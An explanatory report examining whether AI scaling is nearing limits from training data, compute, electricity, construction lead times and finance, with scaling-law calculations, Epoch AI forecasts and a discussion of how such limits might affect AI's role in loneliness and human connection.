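# Limits to AI scaling and AI's role in human connection

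## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Scaling means improving AI models by using more training data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more computing power. Some researchers now hold the scaling-limited view, which is that scaling will soon stop producing large gains in ability, either because these inputs are running short or because each addition improves models less than the one before. People already use AI for company, for advice about their relationships and for help they once asked other people for, so a limit on the technology might also limit what it can do for human connection.

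*AI Goes Mainstream*, released by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) on 10 November 2026, contains a prominent recent statement about such limits. It is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began in 2014 and asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the twelve-member 2026 panel, which includes Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

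Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve takeaways. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but says it is "running into data and compute constraints". The panel sees the most advanced work moving toward reasoning and inference compute, which is the computing a model uses to answer rather than to train. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says this is because new high-quality text is getting scarce and computing for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

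The headline of Constantin's article describes scaling as "running out of road", which is stronger than anything in the twelve takeaways. The panel describes a shortage of inputs and a change of method, but it doesn't predict in any of the takeaways that AI's abilities will stop growing. If anything, the last takeaway points towards continued growth: few people foresaw where AI would be today, and *if* the pace holds, the next five years should be just as surprising. The panel doesn't forecast whether the pace will hold, and it warns that "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." The AI100 report therefore supports only part of the scaling-limited view.

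### Three links in the claim

The full argument, from scarce data all the way to human relationships, has three links:

1. Inputs will run short. Developers won't be able to get much more useful data or computing power at a price they can pay.
2. Ability will then stop growing, or grow so slowly that nobody much notices.
3. AI's social role will be held back as a result.

If inputs do run short, AI's abilities could still grow, because developers may learn to get more out of what they have. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model trained with the same computing budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests and needed less computing to run. Because it required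 the extra text, the case shows a way around a limit on computing but not a limit on data. The AI100 panel expects more substitution of this general kind. The introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), published by the same institute as the panel's work, opens by describing AI as still advancing rapidly. That is only one sentence, but it shows that people who know the field can see tight inputs and fast progress in the same year.

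If AI models stopped becoming more capable, their social role could still expand, since a technology can keep spreading long after it has stopped changing much. The telephone changed how families kept in touch over several decades, while phone calls themselves stayed much the same. Today's models could likewise get cheaper, reach more people, and be used in better-designed products. Conversely, models might become far more capable and still do nothing for someone who is lonely because of a night shift or a move to a new city.

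Splitting the claim into steps affects how confident anyone should be in the whole. To use invented numbers, someone might see a 90% chance of an input shortage, a 40% chance that AI's abilities will stop improving given that shortage, and a 30% chance of an effect on AI's social role given both. That person should put the chance of all three at about 11%. But an optimist who refutes one step has proved very little about the rest. Showing that data are plentiful, for example, does not show that AI will make anyone less lonely.

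### How developers train a model

Training a language model starts with pretraining. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

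Stanford's review of emerging technologies (2026) puts one training collection at about 10 trillion words, equivalent to around 100 million books. It also cites reports that training GPT-4, now an old model, took about 25,000 specialized chips about 100 days.

Compute is the number of calculations training takes, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore needed roughly 6 × 10²³ calculations.

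A pretrained model continues text well but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training, a later stage, shapes how it behaves. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. This stage strongly influences much of what a user notices in conversation, such as the model's tone or how readily it agrees.

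### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (strictly, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one). N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. The term with N is the extra error from the model's finite size, and the term with D is the extra error from training on a finite amount of text. A and B scale those two errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly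 they shrink as the model and the data grow.

The constants printed in 2022 were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from the position and color of each dot in a published chart, then refitted the formula to 240 of the points. They traced the discrepancy partly to rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fitting program had also stopped too early because the team averaged its errors instead of summing them, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a third fit, with values nearly identical to the corrected ones.

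| Symbol | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | *On the origin of neural scaling laws* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | error no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| A | size of the error from a finite model | 406.4 | 482.0 | 477.8 |
| α | how fast that error shrinks as parameters grow | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | size of the error from finite data | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 2,143.6 |
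| β | how fast that error shrinks as data grow | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With the 2024 constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla. Of that, 1.817 is the floor, 0.082 comes from the model's limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow about 3.2 times, the loss falls to 1.921. Another factor of ten brings it to 1.886, and a third to 1.863. Each step removes about a third of the remaining error above the floor but takes ten times as much compute as the step before. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (Dwyer, 2026) finds these diminishing returns throughout this literature.

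The formula also shows why a shortage of text would hurt. If the supply had run out at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, and the model saw each token once, no model of any size could get its loss below 1.892, however much compute it used. A hundredfold increase in compute, spread evenly over size and data, brings the loss below that level. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each tenfold increase in compute required only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 3.2 times as much text. This is probably the best argument for worrying about data, though the 2022 constants exaggerate it by making Chinchilla's data term about 0.16, roughly double the corrected figure.

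But a flattening loss curve doesn't, on its own, show that ability is flattening too. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at about 2.000, only 0.026 worse than Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. Chinchilla did worse on college mathematics, however, scoring 32% against Gopher's 37%.

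The formula is tentative even as an account of loss. The largest models behind it had about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to much larger ones is extrapolation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also reports that more flexible statistical methods fit the same data better, which makes the floor of 1.82 somewhat less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The formula's general shape seems more reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examines how the constants change when researchers deliberately misstate the models' sizes. When every size was wrong by the same factor, most of the error went into A and α hardly changed, although a systematic bias in the sizes did lower α.

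More important for the scaling-limited view, the formula covers only pretraining. It leaves out post-training and inference compute, and the AI100 panel expects inference compute to be one source of progress. Even if every number in the table is correct, we can't tell from them whether ability will stop growing.

### Social connection and loneliness

The last link, from AI's ability to its social role, needs different terms. Social connection means the number, quality and felt closeness of a person's relationships with other people. An observer could count some of this, such as how many friends someone saw this week, but only the person can report the rest.

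Loneliness is the distress of having less connection than one wants, a definition that goes back to psychologists such as Letitia Anne Peplau and Daniel Perlman. Someone with two friends may therefore be less lonely than someone in a crowded house. Loneliness can fall because a person gains connection or because they come to want less of it. An AI system that reduced a person's desire for company might make them less lonely even as their friendships lapsed.

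Researchers usually measure loneliness by questionnaire, and the UCLA Loneliness Scale is the standard one. Its current long version, which the psychologist Daniel Russell published in 1996, has twenty questions about how often respondents feel, for example, that they lack companionship, are left out or are in tune with the people around them. Answers run from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scores for the nine questions about pleasant feelings, so that a higher total means more loneliness. Totals run from 20 to 80. None of the questions contains the word "lonely", which many people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Large surveys often use a three-question version about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, scored from 3 to 9.

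Studies use different versions, so they are easier to compare by effect size, which is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If scores on the long version have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect size of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points out of a possible 60.

The scale predates AI that people could talk to, so its questions don't consistently distinguish human company from AI. Some are specifically about people, such as whether there are people the respondent can talk to, but the one about companionship doesn't specify who or what provides it. Someone who chats with an AI system every evening could honestly report lacking companionship less, even if their relationships with other people hadn't changed. A lower score means that someone feels better, but finding out whether they are also more connected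 to others takes a separate measurement, such as counting contacts or asking about time spent with friends.

### Three social roles for AI

AI can enter a person's social life in at least three ways, and a limit on scaling need not affect them equally.

An AI companion is a system that someone talks to for company or emotional support. Any relationship is with the system itself. Loneliness is a natural outcome to measure, but a study that measures only loneliness could miss changes in the person's relationships with other people.

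In AI facilitation, the system helps people meet, understand or get on with each other. It might translate between neighbors who share no language, suggest kinder wording for a message to an estranged brother, or introduce two people with the same unusual hobby. Its success depends on what happens between the people, perhaps long after they have closed the app. People might rarely use a facilitator that works well, so hours of use would be a poor measure of success.

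People use everyday assistants for tasks other than companionship, like fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal, so the social effects are a by-product. An office worker who asks an AI system about a formula instead of asking a colleague misses the short chat that would have come with the answer. This is an example of displacement, the loss of contact with people that happens when AI takes over an exchange or the time for it. The by-product can also be good, if the worker finishes early and has dinner with friends. Either effect may be too small to notice on a given day, but across a very large number of users it could add up to more than the total effect of AI companions.

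## Estimating when training data will run short

Developers train language models mostly on human-written text from the public internet, and training sets have grown far faster than people write new text. The best-known estimate of when this text will run short comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much usable text exists and projected the year in which the largest training sets would reach that size. They heavily revised the work in 2024, which made the projected date about four years later.

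### The stock of text and the year it runs out

For the 2022 version, the team estimated the amount of ordinary web text by multiplying the world's population by the share of it online and the amount each user writes. Combining this with several other methods gave an estimated stock of between 70 trillion and 70 quadrillion words, growing by about 7% a year. The range is this wide because it covers very different assumptions about how much text a developer could obtain. The team thought a single rich company such as Google could probably reach 100 trillion words. Reaching 10 quadrillion would take a worldwide effort to record things like every text message, phone call and video meeting.

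Good text is much scarcer. The team counted text as high-quality if it had passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper or upvotes for a web page. They added up digitized books, papers and public code, assumed that these make up 30% to 50% of a good training set, and estimated the total at about 9 trillion words. The largest training set at the time held 2 trillion words, and training sets were growing by more than 50% a year. On those numbers, developers would use up the good text around 2024, and almost certainly before 2027.

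Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 version, gives two reasons why the date moved to 2028. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated books and papers, and there is far more web text than curated text. This finding multiplied the estimate of good text by five. They also found that models can train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. The old figure was about 10 trillion tokens, so the two corrections bring it to between 100 and 250 trillion. The new central estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

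To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to two methods. One continues the historical trend, in which training sets grow about 2.4 times a year. The other starts from compute (6 × parameters × tokens). Hoffmann and colleagues found that a computing budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter, so the best number of tokens, D, for a budget of C calculations is:

D = √(20C / 6)

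The team expected somebody to train a model using 5 × 10²⁸ calculations in 2028, which would require about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. Their median estimate for when the stock runs out is therefore 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this formula recommends, because a small model costs less to run. Epoch AI calls this overtraining. If developers use five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the stock lasts until 2027. At a hundred times, it would have lasted only until 2025. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about tenfold in 2024.

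### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

A separate Epoch AI list of training-set sizes runs to August 2025. The other figures below come from developers' own reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot; *DeepSeek-V4* (2026); *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), both on South Korean models; and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection.

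| Model | Published | Pretraining tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | more than 32 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
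| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | *Motif 3* |
| Beam | November 2026 | 23.8 trillion | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The largest of these sets is about an eighth of the estimated stock and well below the forecast's growth path. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought that to about 145 trillion by now. The only entry that big on Epoch AI's list is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 150 trillion. That figure is doubtful because the list gives 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day.

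The leading closed developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so some may be using far more data. Among developers who do publish, the largest sets have hardly grown since the spring of 2025. If the largest set today has 36 trillion tokens and growth resumes at 2.4 times a year, developers will reach 300 trillion in the first half of 2029. At 1.5 times a year, they won't reach it until 2032. The slowdown might be a sign of scarcity, or developers might have found better uses for their computing budgets. We can't determine which from token counts.

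The counts are rough because each developer splits text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion under any other tokenization scheme its developers compared. About 70% of that text came from Nemotron, a family of collections that Nvidia publishes, so separate training sets can overlap heavily. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens include repeats. Reflection had 13.7 trillion different tokens and used each 1.73 times on average.

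### What a fixed supply of text would cost

The loss formula from 2022 can be used to estimate how much a shortage of training data would raise a model's loss. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, the predicted loss is about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Making both ten times larger lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, increasing the model's size alone cannot bring the predicted loss below about 1.85. The table compares these figures with those from the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

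| Case | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters, ten times the text | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| A hundred times the parameters, same text | 1.871 | 1.909 |
| Limit for a model of any size, same text | 1.853 | 1.892 |

The two middle rows use the same amount of compute, so the difference between them is how much worse a model performs without new text. It is 0.057 with the 2022 constants but only 0.023 with the corrected ones.

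Developers can also train on more than 1.4 trillion tokens. With 300 trillion, the corrected formula gives a data error of about 0.011, a seventh of its value at 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI ran a similar exercise with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Growing the model alone still brought gains equal to about a hundredfold increase in compute before leveling off.

These calculations extrapolate the formula well beyond the experiments behind it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test of such extrapolation on the original data. The researchers fitted the formula to the training runs that used less compute, then used it to predict the results of runs that used up to 50 times as much. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

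The formula still predicts only loss, and it also treats a lack of text as equally harmful to small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the harm grows with the size of the model, so the example is probably too optimistic about very large models trained on little text. But it is too pessimistic in allowing for only one pass through the text.

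### Repeating the same text

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did the standard early study of repetition, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that further passes helped less and less. They described the decline like this:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. D′ is the amount of entirely new text that would be as useful for training as all the passes combined. R* determines how long repetition stays useful, and D′ can never exceed U × (1 + R*), however many passes the developer runs.

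*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) puts R* at 4.4 for ordinary models. At that value, four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over about 3.2 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth 5.3 times as much, and the ceiling is 5.4. If that value holds for a model as large as Beam, Beam's 1.73 passes over 13.7 trillion tokens were as useful as 22.9 trillion new tokens, so Reflection lost almost nothing by repeating data.

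Wu and colleagues mainly studied sparse training, which keeps a share of the model's parameters at zero. Every so often, the training program zeroes the smallest active parameters and reactivates others at random, so no fixed set of parameters is trained repeatedly on the same text. With half the parameters at zero, R* rose to 6.9, which makes sixteen passes over a text equivalent to one pass over about 7.1 times as much distinct text. The fit used models with at most 1.9 billion parameters and 2.6 billion distinct tokens, thousands of times less text than developers now use.

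Repeating training data eventually does harm because the model starts to memorize the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. One remedy is weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero and makes memorizing harder. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 257 million parameters on only 100 million tokens, repeated many times. Its loss on unseen text was 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay.

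They then added a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden, so that the model couldn't rely on memorized details. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. It lowered the loss by only 0.006 in their smallest model but by about 0.03 in the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. The benefit may therefore grow with scale, though all of these models are tiny.

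#### Diffusion models

An ordinary language model predicts text from left to right, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in a passage. Each pass over the same text therefore gives the diffusion model a somewhat different exercise. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary ones when trained on it only once, but tolerate far more repetition. Their formula predicts that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss started to rise.

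Saving text this way would take about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, over a hundred times as many as Chinchilla took, for a model a seventh of the size. This is also an extrapolation, since the largest training set in the team's single-pass experiments had about 260 billion tokens.

The apparent advantage of diffusion models may come mostly from an unfair comparison. In a test by Xu and colleagues using 257-million-parameter models, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88 when both used the usual weight decay. With strong weight decay on both, the large lead disappeared, and the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 against 3.42 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's slight edge means little, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss.

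### Text written by models

Paying people to write more would do little to relieve the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models were reportedly already writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Machine-written text is therefore plentiful, but models may not learn anything from it.

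Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested the most common kind of synthetic data, in which a model rewrites a human document in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. When human text was plentiful, the best share of rewrites for predicting general web text rose with the amount of computation, from under 10% in small runs to 32% at 10²² calculations. The team trained four models at that scale, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites, and the one with 32% predicted this text best.

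That model also outperformed the model that wrote the rewrites on 10 of 16 collections of text, using about a tenth as much training compute, though it was very slightly behind on average over all 16. For mathematics and code, the best share in larger runs was 100%, partly because the rewriting model had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages in the experiment. Some of the "new" knowledge therefore came from human text that the rewriting model had already trained on.

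The team's other experiment is more relevant to a shortage because it used no outside knowledge. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of human text, had it rewrite that text, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best result from repeating the human text alone. Since the rewrites added no facts, my best guess is that their varied wording made memorizing harder, much as hidden tokens do, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

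#### Model collapse

A model that learns from other models' output can also get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, now known as model collapse, in 2023. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand contains a certain regional expression. A random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If it does, a model trained only on that sample won't use the expression, and neither will later models trained only on that model's output. Over several generations, rare material disappears, errors build up, and the text becomes more uniform and less like human writing.

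Collapse is most likely when each generation of models learns mainly from the last one's output, with little human text and no filtering of bad samples. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which more varied data, or a mixture of human and machine text, reduced the damage. The rewriting experiments also avoid the worst of these conditions, since they involve a single generation and every rewrite starts from a human document.

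However, a developer may not know how much machine text is in the mixture, now that so much of it is on the web. Roberts and colleagues kept most machine text out of their human text by using only web pages archived before 2023, but this method also excludes everything people have written since.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Model-written data works best where a program can check it. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a program tests the model's attempts and supplies the reward. The correct answers can go beyond anything in the training text, because the test adds information the model didn't have. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way by playing against itself, and DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from machine-made geometry problems.

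Developers now do this on a very large scale. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, and the company reports that Beam's abilities kept improving as training used more compute. Moonshot built a large system to generate practice tasks for Kimi K2, which also learned by acting in real and simulated environments.

Villalobos and colleagues were unsure in 2024 whether the method would carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check. A program can test code by running it, but it can't easily check whether advice about a quarrel between sisters was good, because the outcome may take months to appear and the sisters may disagree about it. A shortage of human text could therefore affect AI's conversation and advice more than its programming.

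### Private text, other media and the law

Private messages contain a great deal of text about relationships. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps and closed platforms such as Facebook each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to the indexed web would triple the raw supply to about 3 quadrillion tokens. Yet that would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets more than double in size every year.

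Developers are unlikely to get access to most private messages. Training on them would seriously violate the privacy of people who never expected such a use, and would probably bring lawsuits. Competing companies hold the messages, so no single developer could easily combine them. Much of the writing is also lower in quality than ordinary web pages.

The law also limits which published text developers can use. Villalobos and colleagues see a strong case for paying the people who wrote it, and a developer may be unable to use text that anyone can read online if the rights holder requires payment or refuses permission. Developers have room to pay more, since Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories spend vastly more on computing than on data. Licenses can open closed archives, but they mostly determine who may use existing text.

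According to the 2024 estimate, there is too little image or video data for either to prevent a shortage by itself. Scientific records are far larger, with forecasts of 2 million to 40 million terabytes of genetic data a year by 2025, but it isn't clear how much a language model would learn from them.

### Common mistakes in reading the forecast

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, but not all of them are usable, so a forecast that counts them all will put the shortage too late. In 2022 the forecasters put it too early because they underestimated the value of filtered web pages.

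Models can train on the same text more than once, though people often assume they read each text only once. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so it should be compared with the 23.8 trillion tokens Beam processed. Using the 13.7 trillion different tokens instead would count the benefit of repetition twice and make the remaining supply look larger than it is.

Models can learn from more than pretraining text, so a shortage of it in 2028 need not stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would probably get past the shortage by using machine-written data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about 60% a year, partly by getting more out of the same text.

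Most of these methods use extra computing so that developers need less text. Each additional pass over the same text takes as much computing as the first, hidden-token training runs every passage through the model twice, and Reflection's reinforcement learning used 10,500 advanced chips for four weeks. How long the text lasts therefore depends a good deal on how much computing developers can get.

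## Estimating how far computing power can grow

To get more compute, a developer needs chips, electricity, finished buildings, money, and the consent of neighbors and governments. None of these does much good without the others. Chips can't train a model without power, for example. The scarcest input therefore limits compute at any given time. Estimating that limit means asking how much of each input there is, how fast its supply is growing, and what would make it run short before the rest.

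Published growth rates for compute vary from about 2.5-fold to 5-fold a year, mostly because they cover different quantities. The leading developers' compute is growing faster than world sales of computing power because they are buying a rising share of the world's chips. The compute used for a single training run can grow even faster if a developer also devotes a larger share of its chips to it. Growth that comes from a rising share has to end when that share reaches 100%, if not before.

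### Chips

Epoch AI measures the world's supply of AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the leading AI chip of 2023) that could do the same number of calculations per second. Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though data centers had not yet switched on all of those chips.

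In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant. It may only be a lull between products, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

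Growth in computing power can slow considerably without making new compute scarce. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the industry sells at least 1.5 times as much computing power in a year as in all earlier years combined.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another, and newer chips do both much faster. But Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is rising much faster than the capacity to produce them, so companies have to decide which products get the scarce compute.

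The leading developers can still increase their computing power faster than the world total grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip factories increased their output. Chips would become the tightest limit if demand exceeded what those factories could make even after upgrades.

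### Electric power

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whose computing equipment Epoch AI put at 946 megawatts in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Some of that growth needs no extra electricity. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing capacity grew faster than power, roughly quadrupling each year while power roughly tripled, because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt.

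Tripling is still far beyond what electricity planners expect. Pew Research Center cites an International Energy Agency projection that the electricity use of all US data centers will grow from 183 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 426 in 2030. That is growth of 15% a year, from an average draw of about 21 gigawatts to about 49. OpenAI alone expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If several developers have plans on that scale, either the projection is much too low or some of the plans will fail.

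Developers are trying to bypass the grid by building their own power stations. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centers, over three times the average draw projected for 2030. Other companies are building another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants for the grid, largely because of data centers.

The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press coverage, lists shortages of gas turbines and workers, overloaded grids and slow permits as obstacles to construction. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data center capacity may be built in the near term. But half of the planned 177 gigawatts would still be nearly twice the projected average draw, so the timing of the power supply looks more worrying than the total amount. Power would be the first limit on growth if turbine makers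 couldn't expand quickly enough, or if regulators kept blocking the pipelines that new gas plants need.

### Construction time

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because of lead times, meaning the time between planning a new model and putting it into use. Larger investments have longer lead times because developers have to wait for slower steps.

| What the developer has to wait for | Compute investment by one developer | Lead time |
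|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Constructing a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Constructing a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

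Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They don't know what the extra compute will earn, so they would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide about the next one. If each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time, they have to wait longer each time to see the results. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth of compute around 2030. Allowing for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

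The direction of the effect seems right, but its size is uncertain. The main estimate is about a year for each tenfold increase, yet a later passage in the same article uses eight months as the baseline and treats four months as plausible. Actual projects vary even more. The first Colossus data center took 122 days to build, while Meta's Hyperion is likely to take four to five years. The argument applies to a developer's total compute, but Epoch AI thought that individual training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, as developers gave them a larger share of that total.

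So far, spending has sped up. The forecast was based on OpenAI's compute spending growing about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. In Epoch AI's data for late 2026, the trend was threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it isn't decisive, because much of the capacity that opened in 2026 comes from decisions made in 2024 and 2025. Trouble with projects planned since then would show up in 2027 or 2028, and first-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline.

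### Money

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. By October, according to Fortune, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Their combined total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this spending is not for AI.

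AI developers have also made very large spending commitments. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the total compute bill in Anthropic's draft S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, at $750 billion. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost the company almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. At that rate, spending $750 billion would take about 19 years.

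#### Why finance might break first

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to pay for growth by borrowing, selling shares or drawing down savings.

Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total AI investment to more than double annually, even as chips improve. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's world economy.

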